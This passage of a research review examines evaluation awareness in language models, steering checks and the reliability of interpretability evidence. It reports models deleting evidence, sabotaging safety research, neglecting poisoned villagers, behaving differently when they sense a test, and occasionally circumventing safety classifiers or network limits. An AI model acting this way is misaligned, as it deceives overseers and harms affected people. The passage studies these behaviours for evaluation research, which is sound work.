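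In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing trade secrets with students, and it had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic weakened a direction for "undergoing testing", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had contributed to the refusal. But Anthropic also points out that the steered model did not discuss the deletion, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves. The steering may instead have made it reason less well.

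### How much of the improvement came from awareness

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. But even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, which sabotaged research in over 40 per cent of the scenarios that tested for sabotage. The financial tests are also reassuring, because Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in them, although it mentioned testing in only 10 per cent of cases. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi adds that the model improved in situations that could easily occur in real use, where it couldn't have known it was being tested.

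However, the 8 to 9 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside tests. The figure is too low if steering left some of the awareness in place, and too high if it impaired the model's judgement in other ways. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effects it could get without garbling the output.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the early version of Sonnet 4.5. Under steering, the early version almost entirely stopped mentioning tests. Its rate of harmful actions rose by more than the final version's, and in some cases exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness. The final version may instead have been harder to steer, so that more of its awareness remained.

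Two further analyses didn't involve steering. In 1,000 responses from the early version, the four features predicted which responses would be harmful slightly better than chance, even among those that didn't mention a test. Anthropic stresses that the relationship was weak. The second analysis exaggerated the differences between two models. If $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, the exaggerated model chooses its words using

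$$z = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives Sonnet 4.5 and an $\alpha$ of −1 gives the older model. At $\alpha = 1$, the exaggerated model mentioned testing more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5's output scores already contained some sign that it recognised the test, though amplification could also create remarks that Sonnet 4.5 was very unlikely to make.

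In a separate set of 50 longer tests, a second AI model played the user and the environment. In one, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine whose waste was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part. When Anthropic weakened the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model put production first, even after learning that people were ill. The strongest effects in these tests were clearly larger than those of random features.

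A simpler explanation for this example may be that weakening the feature made the model overlook the wrongdoing as well as the test. The feature also makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely, and a model has to notice that something is wrong to refuse. This can't explain every case, because in another scenario the steered model stated that using private data broke the rules and then used it anyway. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its directions mix awareness with ethics, because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. That argument supports the sentence pairs more than it supports this feature.

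### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the steering check on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), weakening the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and had little effect on other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use. The second interpretation is close to the simpler explanation of the mining example.

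According to thezvi, steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but in at least some measurements it had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. If so, much of the awareness remained under steering, and a modest change in behaviour is weak evidence that awareness has little effect on behaviour.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, as it had in Claude Opus 4.8, and said the models did not always voice it. That month it also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic added that this awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly, but that the trend deserved attention.

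A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It also objects that most of the AI models evaluating the results belong to the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may come from shared assumptions.

The main results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, include evidence from real use as well as staged tests. Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company and found that it tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses, apparently to finish the user's task. Monitoring real work avoids unrealistic scenarios. But ordinary work rarely presents the dilemmas used in staged tests, so a low rate there is weak evidence of how the model would handle them.

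### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

Outside evaluators often can't steer a company's model because they lack access to its weights, but they can use its behaviour to measure its awareness of being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. Another AI model simulated the users and the results of the assistants' actions. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some cases, but every one they checked by hand was a false alarm.

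A model might recognise such a test by its environment, for example if a simulated program returns implausible results. It might also recognise the test by its task, because few real users ask for anything like it. To separate these cues, Souly and colleagues collected records of their institute's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then had the models do the same kinds of task in the simulation. Any difference between the two sets of records should come from the environment. The sabotage scenarios used the same simulation but different tasks.

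The researchers gave each of three models two records at a time and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When the two records had matching tasks, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When one record came from a sabotage scenario, all three models chose it more often. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and the models probably recognised the sabotage tests mostly from their tasks.

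The real records all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work, so a difference in writing style could have influenced the other two models' answers. Also, accuracy well below 50 per cent would mean that a model could tell the records apart but labelled them the wrong way round.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model's awareness of being tested does less harm to a test when it comes from the task than when it comes from the environment. A model that becomes suspicious whenever it has a chance to sabotage research would also be suspicious if the chance were real, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This is a good argument when the same tasks occur in tests and in real use. It is weaker for tasks that companies don't yet give to models, because those tasks may no longer arouse suspicion once they become routine.

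The team also counted how often the models mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked:

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 was less aware by this measure. But when the researchers asked it directly, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real work, by 2 to 3 points on some versions of the question. So fewer remarks don't show that a model has become worse at recognising tests.

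The simulation could distort such counts too, because the AI model running it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again if the assistant mentioned a test. Counting only the final attempt would miss the earlier remark. Souly and colleagues therefore measured awareness on the final attempt, on any attempt, and as an average over all attempts.

### Representation and speech in six open models

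An outside evaluator once declined to assess the alignment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites this case from one of Anthropic's reports. Evaluators who rely on such remarks need to know how well they reflect what the model represents. Heidari and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

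They found a direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then measured how well the direction separated real conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer but fell below 0.5 at several others. A random direction didn't produce this separation. But benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, so it would be useful to compare these results with a floor like Garg's, based on the words alone.

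The models rarely mentioned being tested. An AI judge scored 3,000 responses from each model on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (a deliberate change of behaviour). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses scored 0, and at most 0.2 per cent scored 2 or 3. The direction's reading for a prompt only weakly predicted the judge's score, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

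That correlation is less damning than it looks, because so few scores were above zero. If a share $p$ of responses mention testing and a perfect probe ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation is only

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

if we treat all the nonzero scores as equal. For the model with the most nonzero scores, 6.1 per cent, the maximum is 0.41. For the one with the fewest, 0.17 per cent, it is 0.07. Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.188 was about half of its maximum of 0.39. The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence that the two measures disagree. In four of the six models, a random direction correlated with the judge's scores at least as well as the awareness direction did.

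Steering towards the evaluation side made the models talk about testing more. In the four models the team steered, the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't validate Anthropic's check, which weakens awareness and measures harmful actions. Adding a direction for "AI evaluator" may also bring up the subject of evaluation without changing whether the model treats the prompt as a test.

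Heidari and colleagues also examined earlier stages of training for two of the models. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, already separated tests from conversations. The separation improved after the first stage of training on example responses, and the direction changed little after that. Some of what researchers call evaluation awareness may therefore begin as knowledge of what benchmark questions look like.

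### Is the effect specific to the direction?

Anthropic's random features address the objection that any strong disturbance would have made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains why random directions are a weaker control than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one under test. The comparison can therefore show only that the tested direction has a larger effect than directions almost unrelated to it.

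They studied a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B give truthful answers instead of agreeing with the user. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on unrelated text. They measured this effect as

$$\kappa = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p_{\text{steered}}\big)$$

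where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far steering changes the model's probabilities for the next token. They kept $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11 for every direction.

The real direction moved the model's logits towards the truthful answer by 4.23 on average. Luo and colleagues compared this direction with three sets of 320 control directions. The first set was random. The second consisted of random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The real direction was an average of differences between paired examples, so for the third set they reversed the sign of each difference with a probability of one half and averaged them again.

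| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real direction | Adjusted p-value | Cosine with the real direction above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the main eight | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The researchers had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the real direction passed against the first two sets and failed against the third. The four controls that beat it had cosines with it between 0.80 and 0.93, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) If the differences between the paired examples are nearly parallel, reversing some of them and averaging gives a vector that still lies close to the same line. The failure therefore shows that this control can't separate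 the real direction from others very similar to it, not that the effect was unspecific.

Luo and colleagues also required the effect to hold for the items that responded least. The seventh-lowest of the 128 items moved by 1.5 the wrong way, and the real direction failed this requirement against all three sets. To check that their full test could be passed, they applied it to steering that makes a model continue in French, which passed in both models they tried. Steering against toxic language passed in one and failed in the other. The study covers few behaviours and one way of building directions, so it doesn't establish how often steering in general has specific effects.

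Anthropic's check used only ten random features. By the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a single direction that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. Choosing the most effective of 14 directions weakens the comparison further. Anthropic also matched the random features to its chosen features by vector length, not by their effect on unrelated text, and did not standardise the length of the four sentence-pair directions. The random features are therefore a poor control for the deleted-files example, which used one of those four directions. A stricter control would weaken a related concept, such as general caution or suspicion of fraud, while affecting unrelated text by the same amount. If that caused as many harmful actions, Anthropic's result would be weak evidence about awareness of testing.

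Controls of this kind can show that an effect is specific, but they can't show that the check would detect a model whose good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Testing that requires models with a known difference, like the ones Kaleem built to hide facts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained several models to act differently in evaluations. If weakening the directions for testing made such models behave as they do outside evaluations, a small effect on a new model would be better evidence that its good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test.

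## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 left open how the model behaves outside tests. Most of the earlier disputes ended more clearly, because researchers found an experiment for which the competing explanations predicted different results. Here are ten of the claims side by side:

| Claim | First instrument | Second instrument | What was wrong | What settled it |
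|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier recognises horses | Benchmark score | Attribution maps | The conclusion from the score | Removing and adding the source tag |
| A network detects COVID-19 | Score on images from the same archives | Attribution maps | The conclusion from the score | Outside images and swapped letters |
| A text-to-SQL model reads the schema | Accuracy on names | Patching rules | Both, since a schema-blind copy did well on each | Queries with and without a schema |
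| A model has a map of Manhattan | Next-token test | Current-state probe | The conclusion from both | Detours and longer continuations |
| Othello-GPT stores the board in a complicated form | Linear probe for black and white | Linear probe for "mine" and "yours" | The first probe's labels | Changing a disc's owner with one vector |
| A network learns nothing new before its test accuracy jumps | Test accuracy | Restricted and excluded loss | The conclusion from the flat accuracy | Working out the method from the weights |
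| Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 | The model's own description | Attribution graph | Probably the description | Partly open |
| An unlearned model no longer holds a fact | Accuracy | Probes and patching | Accuracy and, for RMU, the probe | Relearning |
| Successful edits confirm where a fact is stored | Causal tracing | Editing | The conclusion from the edits | Editing the same facts in other layers |
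| Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves as well outside tests | Staged scenarios | Steering against test awareness | Unclear | Nothing yet |

In most rows the readings were accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. The Fisher vector classifier did rank horse photographs well, and the probe could locate the taxi. Repeating either measurement would have confirmed the reading without testing the conclusion.

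Controlled behavioural experiments settled four of the ten claims: those about horses, COVID-19, the database schema and the map of Manhattan. Researchers changed the input or some of the model's earlier steps and looked at what it did next. For the claims about unlearning and the storage of facts, researchers also checked the model's answers, but first they retrained the model or edited its weights. The claims about Othello and modular addition needed evidence from inside the network.

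This count partly reflects the kinds of claim in the table. The four claims that behavioural experiments settled were about what a model's answers depend on. The claims about Othello and addition were about how a network stores a board or comes to compute a sum, which can differ between two networks that give the same answers. Behavioural experiments were also guided by other instruments. Lapuschkin's team knew to remove the source tag only because they had seen it on the attribution maps.

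The methods also failed in different ways. Testing models on new examples didn't reveal misleading cues that were also in the old examples, and editing the input didn't reveal cues that nobody had thought of. Probes detected some information that the model didn't use, and some interventions gave positive results for networks without the mechanism in question.

Several pairs of instruments had more in common than their names suggest. The next-token test and the current-state probe both examined a single moment of the taxi ride. Guo's team used probes both to choose which layers to edit and to check the result. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 with and without steering on the same 100 scenarios, so anything unrealistic in those scenarios could have affected both rates. Every linear probe for black and white on Othello-GPT used the same unsuitable labels.

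### The dispute over weight

When behavioural and mechanistic evidence conflict, researchers disagree about which should count for more. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the answer depends on what researchers already know about the system. Any test result depends partly on auxiliary factors, which affect performance independently of the ability in question. To find how well a hypothesis $H$ predicts a result $E$, a researcher has to average over these factors:

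$$P(E \mid H) = \sum_a P(E \mid H, a)\,P(a)$$

where $a$ stands for one possible state of the factors, and the formula assumes that they don't depend on $H$. For people, decades of research have described factors such as attention, motivation and the limits of working memory, and have narrowed down the strategies a person might plausibly use. A behavioural experiment can then separate the remaining strategies. For language models, researchers know much less about the effects of prompt format or training data, and have little idea in advance which strategies a model may have learned. Many strategies therefore fit the same behaviour.

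The invented benchmark from the discussion of shared error can illustrate this. A model with the ability passed with probability 0.95 and a model with a shortcut with probability 0.30, a likelihood ratio of 3.17. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the questions were in the training data, in which case either model passes. The probabilities become

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.97 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.58$$

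The ratio falls to 1.67. Failures lose even more of their value as evidence if there is instead a 40 per cent chance that the wording defeats both kinds of model. A failure then favours the shortcut by only 1.9 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 without that risk.

The paper concludes that mechanistic evidence can distinguish strategies that behavioural evidence can't, because it gives more direct access to a model's representations and computations. This is convincing for two strategies that always produce the same answers. But the sum over auxiliary factors applies to mechanistic experiments too. The result of a patching experiment can depend on the choice of altered prompt, the layer and whether the patch activates a dormant pathway. Researchers know little about how often these factors produce misleading results. In the text-to-SQL case, a schema-blind copy made it possible to estimate the chances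 of passing the patching test, and one pass had a likelihood ratio of only 1.29. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about behavioural tests, too, by rewording the questions or checking the training data.

In the draft philosophy paper *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) give priority to behavioural evidence. They discuss claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions, which researchers often support by finding a suitable representation inside it. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation, because acceptance varies with the stakes and belief should not. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could respond to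 either state.

They follow an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid jamming each other's sense of location. Experimenters studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed.

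The fish example is a good reason to let behaviour guide the search for mechanisms, but it doesn't show that behavioural evidence should take precedence when the two kinds conflict. A researcher could also run a probe in conversations with different stakes, though Friedman and Duede think designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. They don't want to abandon mechanistic work. They also acknowledge that a model may change its behaviour when it detects that it is being observed, which is when behavioural evidence is weakest.

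*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, by Cherep, Singh and Maes, criticises single performance scores more than mechanistic evidence. It describes simple robot controllers that ignore their sensors and still compete with trained ones on standard walking benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse and the simple ones kept working. The benchmark scores did not show this difference, but a behavioural test under altered conditions was enough to find it.

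The worry that mechanistic findings don't generalise is more prominent in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues. They cite edits that revert when someone rewords the prompt and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that this happens because the original experiment often couldn't distinguish the researcher's hypothesis from its rivals. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't tell which of them a direction tracks by collecting more of the same data, but they can by collecting data in which one changes without the other.

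### Three standards for mechanistic evidence

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues argue that mechanistic work can count as a way of evaluating models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They illustrate these standards with a neuron in a translation model that is active whenever the Spanish output is masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and reproducing the result on that data doesn't show which. The two readings make different predictions for a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, and only one would mean that the model is biased.

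They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. None of the four meets all three standards. The table has no separate entry for patching or ablation, which many of the stronger results about Othello, addition and unlearning relied on. A benchmark score that changes with the wording of the questions would also have trouble meeting the second standard.

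The third standard softens the dispute over how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Someone who claims to have found a mechanism has to predict what the model will do in a new situation, and then check. Mechanistic evidence can suggest predictions that nobody would have thought of from the outputs alone, but it still takes a behavioural test to show whether they are right.

### How far circuit findings can be trusted

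Mechanistic findings can also depend on small choices in the analysis. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. One network could use all its weights, while training kept 75 per cent of the other's at zero. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from both and compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each, using the Jaccard index:

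$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten heads with eight in common have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

A shared tie-breaking rule made the two networks appear to use largely the same heads on proofs that both got right, with an average index of 0.666. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose among them in the order of their numbering, which presumably favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the networks, circuits and scores unchanged, the index fell to 0.028, the equivalent of about half a head in common.

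Comparing groups of connections gave an overlap index of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. This low overlap does not necessarily mean the method failed, since two networks can do the same task in different ways. Repeated extractions from one network, which test the method's repeatability, gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80. However, for the network with most weights at zero, the random baseline was already 0.75 to 0.77. Agreement between the rankings of the connections was more clearly above chance.

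Some findings held up better. The order of the training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu varied how they extracted the circuits. They also removed the components that were in a circuit for combined proof rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. In the network whose weights were mostly zero, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 per cent. An extracted circuit can therefore matter to a behaviour even if its list of parts isn't a reliable basis for comparing networks. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the extraction rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with any such comparison.

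In *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Long (2025) proposes stricter conditions for accepting a circuit. Removing the circuit must damage the behaviour, and patching in its activations from another input must transfer the behaviour. Both effects must also hold when the researcher changes the input's form but not its meaning, for example by translating it. For the bookshelf problem, a circuit for the third book's thickness would have to pass both tests in English, German and Spanish.

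The researcher samples many interventions and calculates the share $T(e)$ that have the predicted result in each setting $e$, such as each language. The rule accepts the circuit if

$$\min_e T(e) \geq \eta$$

The researcher sets the threshold $\eta$ so that only a chosen small share of placebo circuits pass. These circuits are either random or built to detect something irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt. Unlike the text-to-SQL test, this test would then have a known false-pass rate, at least for placebos of that kind. But Long proposes experiments and reports no results. More than one circuit may pass. The conditions also all rely on interventions scored from the same outputs, so a scoring error would affect them all.

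Researchers can also claim more than their experiments show. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They assigned each method and each claim to one of three levels, from lowest to highest: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent) used language from a higher level than the method. Most of these were one level too high, typically because the paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Another 23 were two levels too high, such as claims about what a model "encodes" that were based on a probe result.

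The share depends on how strictly one reads such words. It fell to 47.0 per cent when Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrasing. Language models annotated the claims, and seven of them agreed moderately on the size of the gaps, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were trained on overlapping text, which may explain some of their agreement. Joshi and colleagues stress that the count measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not whether the experiments were wrong.

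### Anthropic's test of three reading tools

A mechanistic tool may give accurate readings and still add nothing to what a careful reader could learn from the model's output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with CHIVE, a system developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, which the agent attributed to misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

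The researchers used thousands of such investigations to test whether tools that read the model's activations help predict the effect of an edit. A second agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) read the transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to such a tool. The three tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder.

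None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting models, even after manual and automated attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The natural-language autoencoder did help in the coding example, because it described the model as generating a random integer between "min" and "max". In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

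Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier exercises, where investigators looked for behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. The lack of any benefit is therefore more surprising, though the earlier exercises may have been easier for the tools. A small benefit could also have gone unnoticed. Some of the answers that the agents had to predict may have been wrong, because the difference between two rates, each based on 30 responses, can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points.

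The result applies to tools that only read activations, not to patching or the steering in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, which change the model and observe the effect. It also applies to statements in system cards about what a model "knew" or "viewed" as legitimate when the evidence is a reading. Such a statement usually suggests that the model would have acted differently without that belief, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues consider tool readings only suggestive evidence for causal claims. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader of the transcript would have concluded.

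They also give reasons for caution about their own test. Most of the behaviours were simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. Anyone who can sample from the model can run the edited prompt, so the test covers only questions that don't need an internal tool. Researchers mainly want such tools for questions that no prompt edit can answer, and for those questions they have nothing to check the tools' readings against.

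The same experiments were useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models then got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answer, although the training included no such hints.

### Why the cases give no rate of success

The table can't show how often second instruments find a fault, because researchers can publish a paper when they find that a famous benchmark rewards copyright marks, but may not write it up when they check a classifier and find nothing unusual.

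Suppose researchers check 100 models and 10 of them rely on a shortcut. If they publish 8 of those 10 cases and 9 of the other 90, almost half of the published cases will involve a shortcut, although only a tenth of the models did. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how common shortcuts are.

Selection also happens within studies. Lindsey's team published attribution graphs from the minority of prompts where the method worked well. Some researchers built the fault into the model themselves, as with the schema-blind copy and the models that suppressed birth cities. Those experiments can show whether an instrument detects a known fault, but not how common the fault is elsewhere.

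Studies that apply one method to many cases and report all the results give better evidence of how often it works. Wu's team tried to prove the accuracy of 100 networks and got no guarantee for about half. CHIVE also reports a result across a large collection of behaviours, whether or not the tools helped. Even these rates apply only to networks or behaviours similar to those tested.

### Cost and access

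The choice of instrument often depends on what a researcher is allowed to see. Each row of this table requires more access than the one before:

| Access | Tests that become possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and text out | Edited inputs, paraphrases | CHIVE's experiments, comparing queries with and without a schema |
| Output probabilities | Checks on answers the model doesn't give | Compression test for street maps, log-probability of a forgotten city |
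| Weights | Probes, patching, steering, relearning | Othello boards, unlearning, test awareness |
| Training data and the means to train | Comparison models with a known difference | Schema-blind copy, model retrained without the forget set |

Outside researchers usually have only the first kind of access to the largest commercial models, and sometimes part of the second. Mechanistic results about open models may not hold for commercial ones. A commercial model's developer can run every test in the table and decides which results to publish, so readers may have to trust one organisation for both the model and the evidence about it.

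Access to a model's weights isn't always enough, because several of the clearest results also needed a comparison model that lacked the ability being tested or had never seen the relevant facts. Such models are cheap to train at the scale of the text-to-SQL study, but not at the scale of a leading commercial model. Evaluators of large models therefore often have to work without the comparison they need to interpret a measurement.

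Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions take many experiments, and that people may have to label the outputs. Long expects to have to choose which circuits to test because testing them all would take too much computing power. It therefore makes sense to start with a controlled behavioural test where one exists, and to save interventions for questions about how a model gets its answers, or for cases where the model may recognise the test.

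### When instruments agree, disagree or find nothing

When two instruments agree, researchers should next ask how likely that agreement would be if the claim were false. They can test this directly by running both instruments on a model that lacks the ability. If they have no such model, they can change whatever the instruments share and see whether they still agree. They should also limit the claim to what the instruments tested. The tests of the taxi model, for example, did not include finding a new route.

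If the two measurements conflict, both may be correct, because they may be evidence about different claims. When they concern the same claim, researchers can look for a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, as they did by putting the tag on a sports car to test the horse classifier. When nobody can run such a test, the right decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A hospital should not use a network that fails on outside images, even if nobody yet knows why it fails. A developer who has promised to erase someone's data should not claim success while relearning still restores it, whatever the accuracy score.

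An instrument that finds nothing may be unable to detect what the researcher is looking for. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on animals, where failing to detect a capacity doesn't establish that it is absent. If an instrument detects a property with probability $s$ when it is present, and reports it with probability $f$ when it is absent, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

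$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose that $f$ is 0.05 and the property has a 50 per cent chance of being present. If the instrument detects the property in 90 per cent of the models that have it ($s = 0.9$), a negative result lowers that probability to about 10 per cent. If $s$ is only 0.2, the probability falls to about 46 per cent. Researchers can estimate $s$ by testing the instrument on models known to have the property. Until they do, a probe that finds no trace of a fact, or a steering experiment that causes no harmful actions, is weak evidence that the property is absent.
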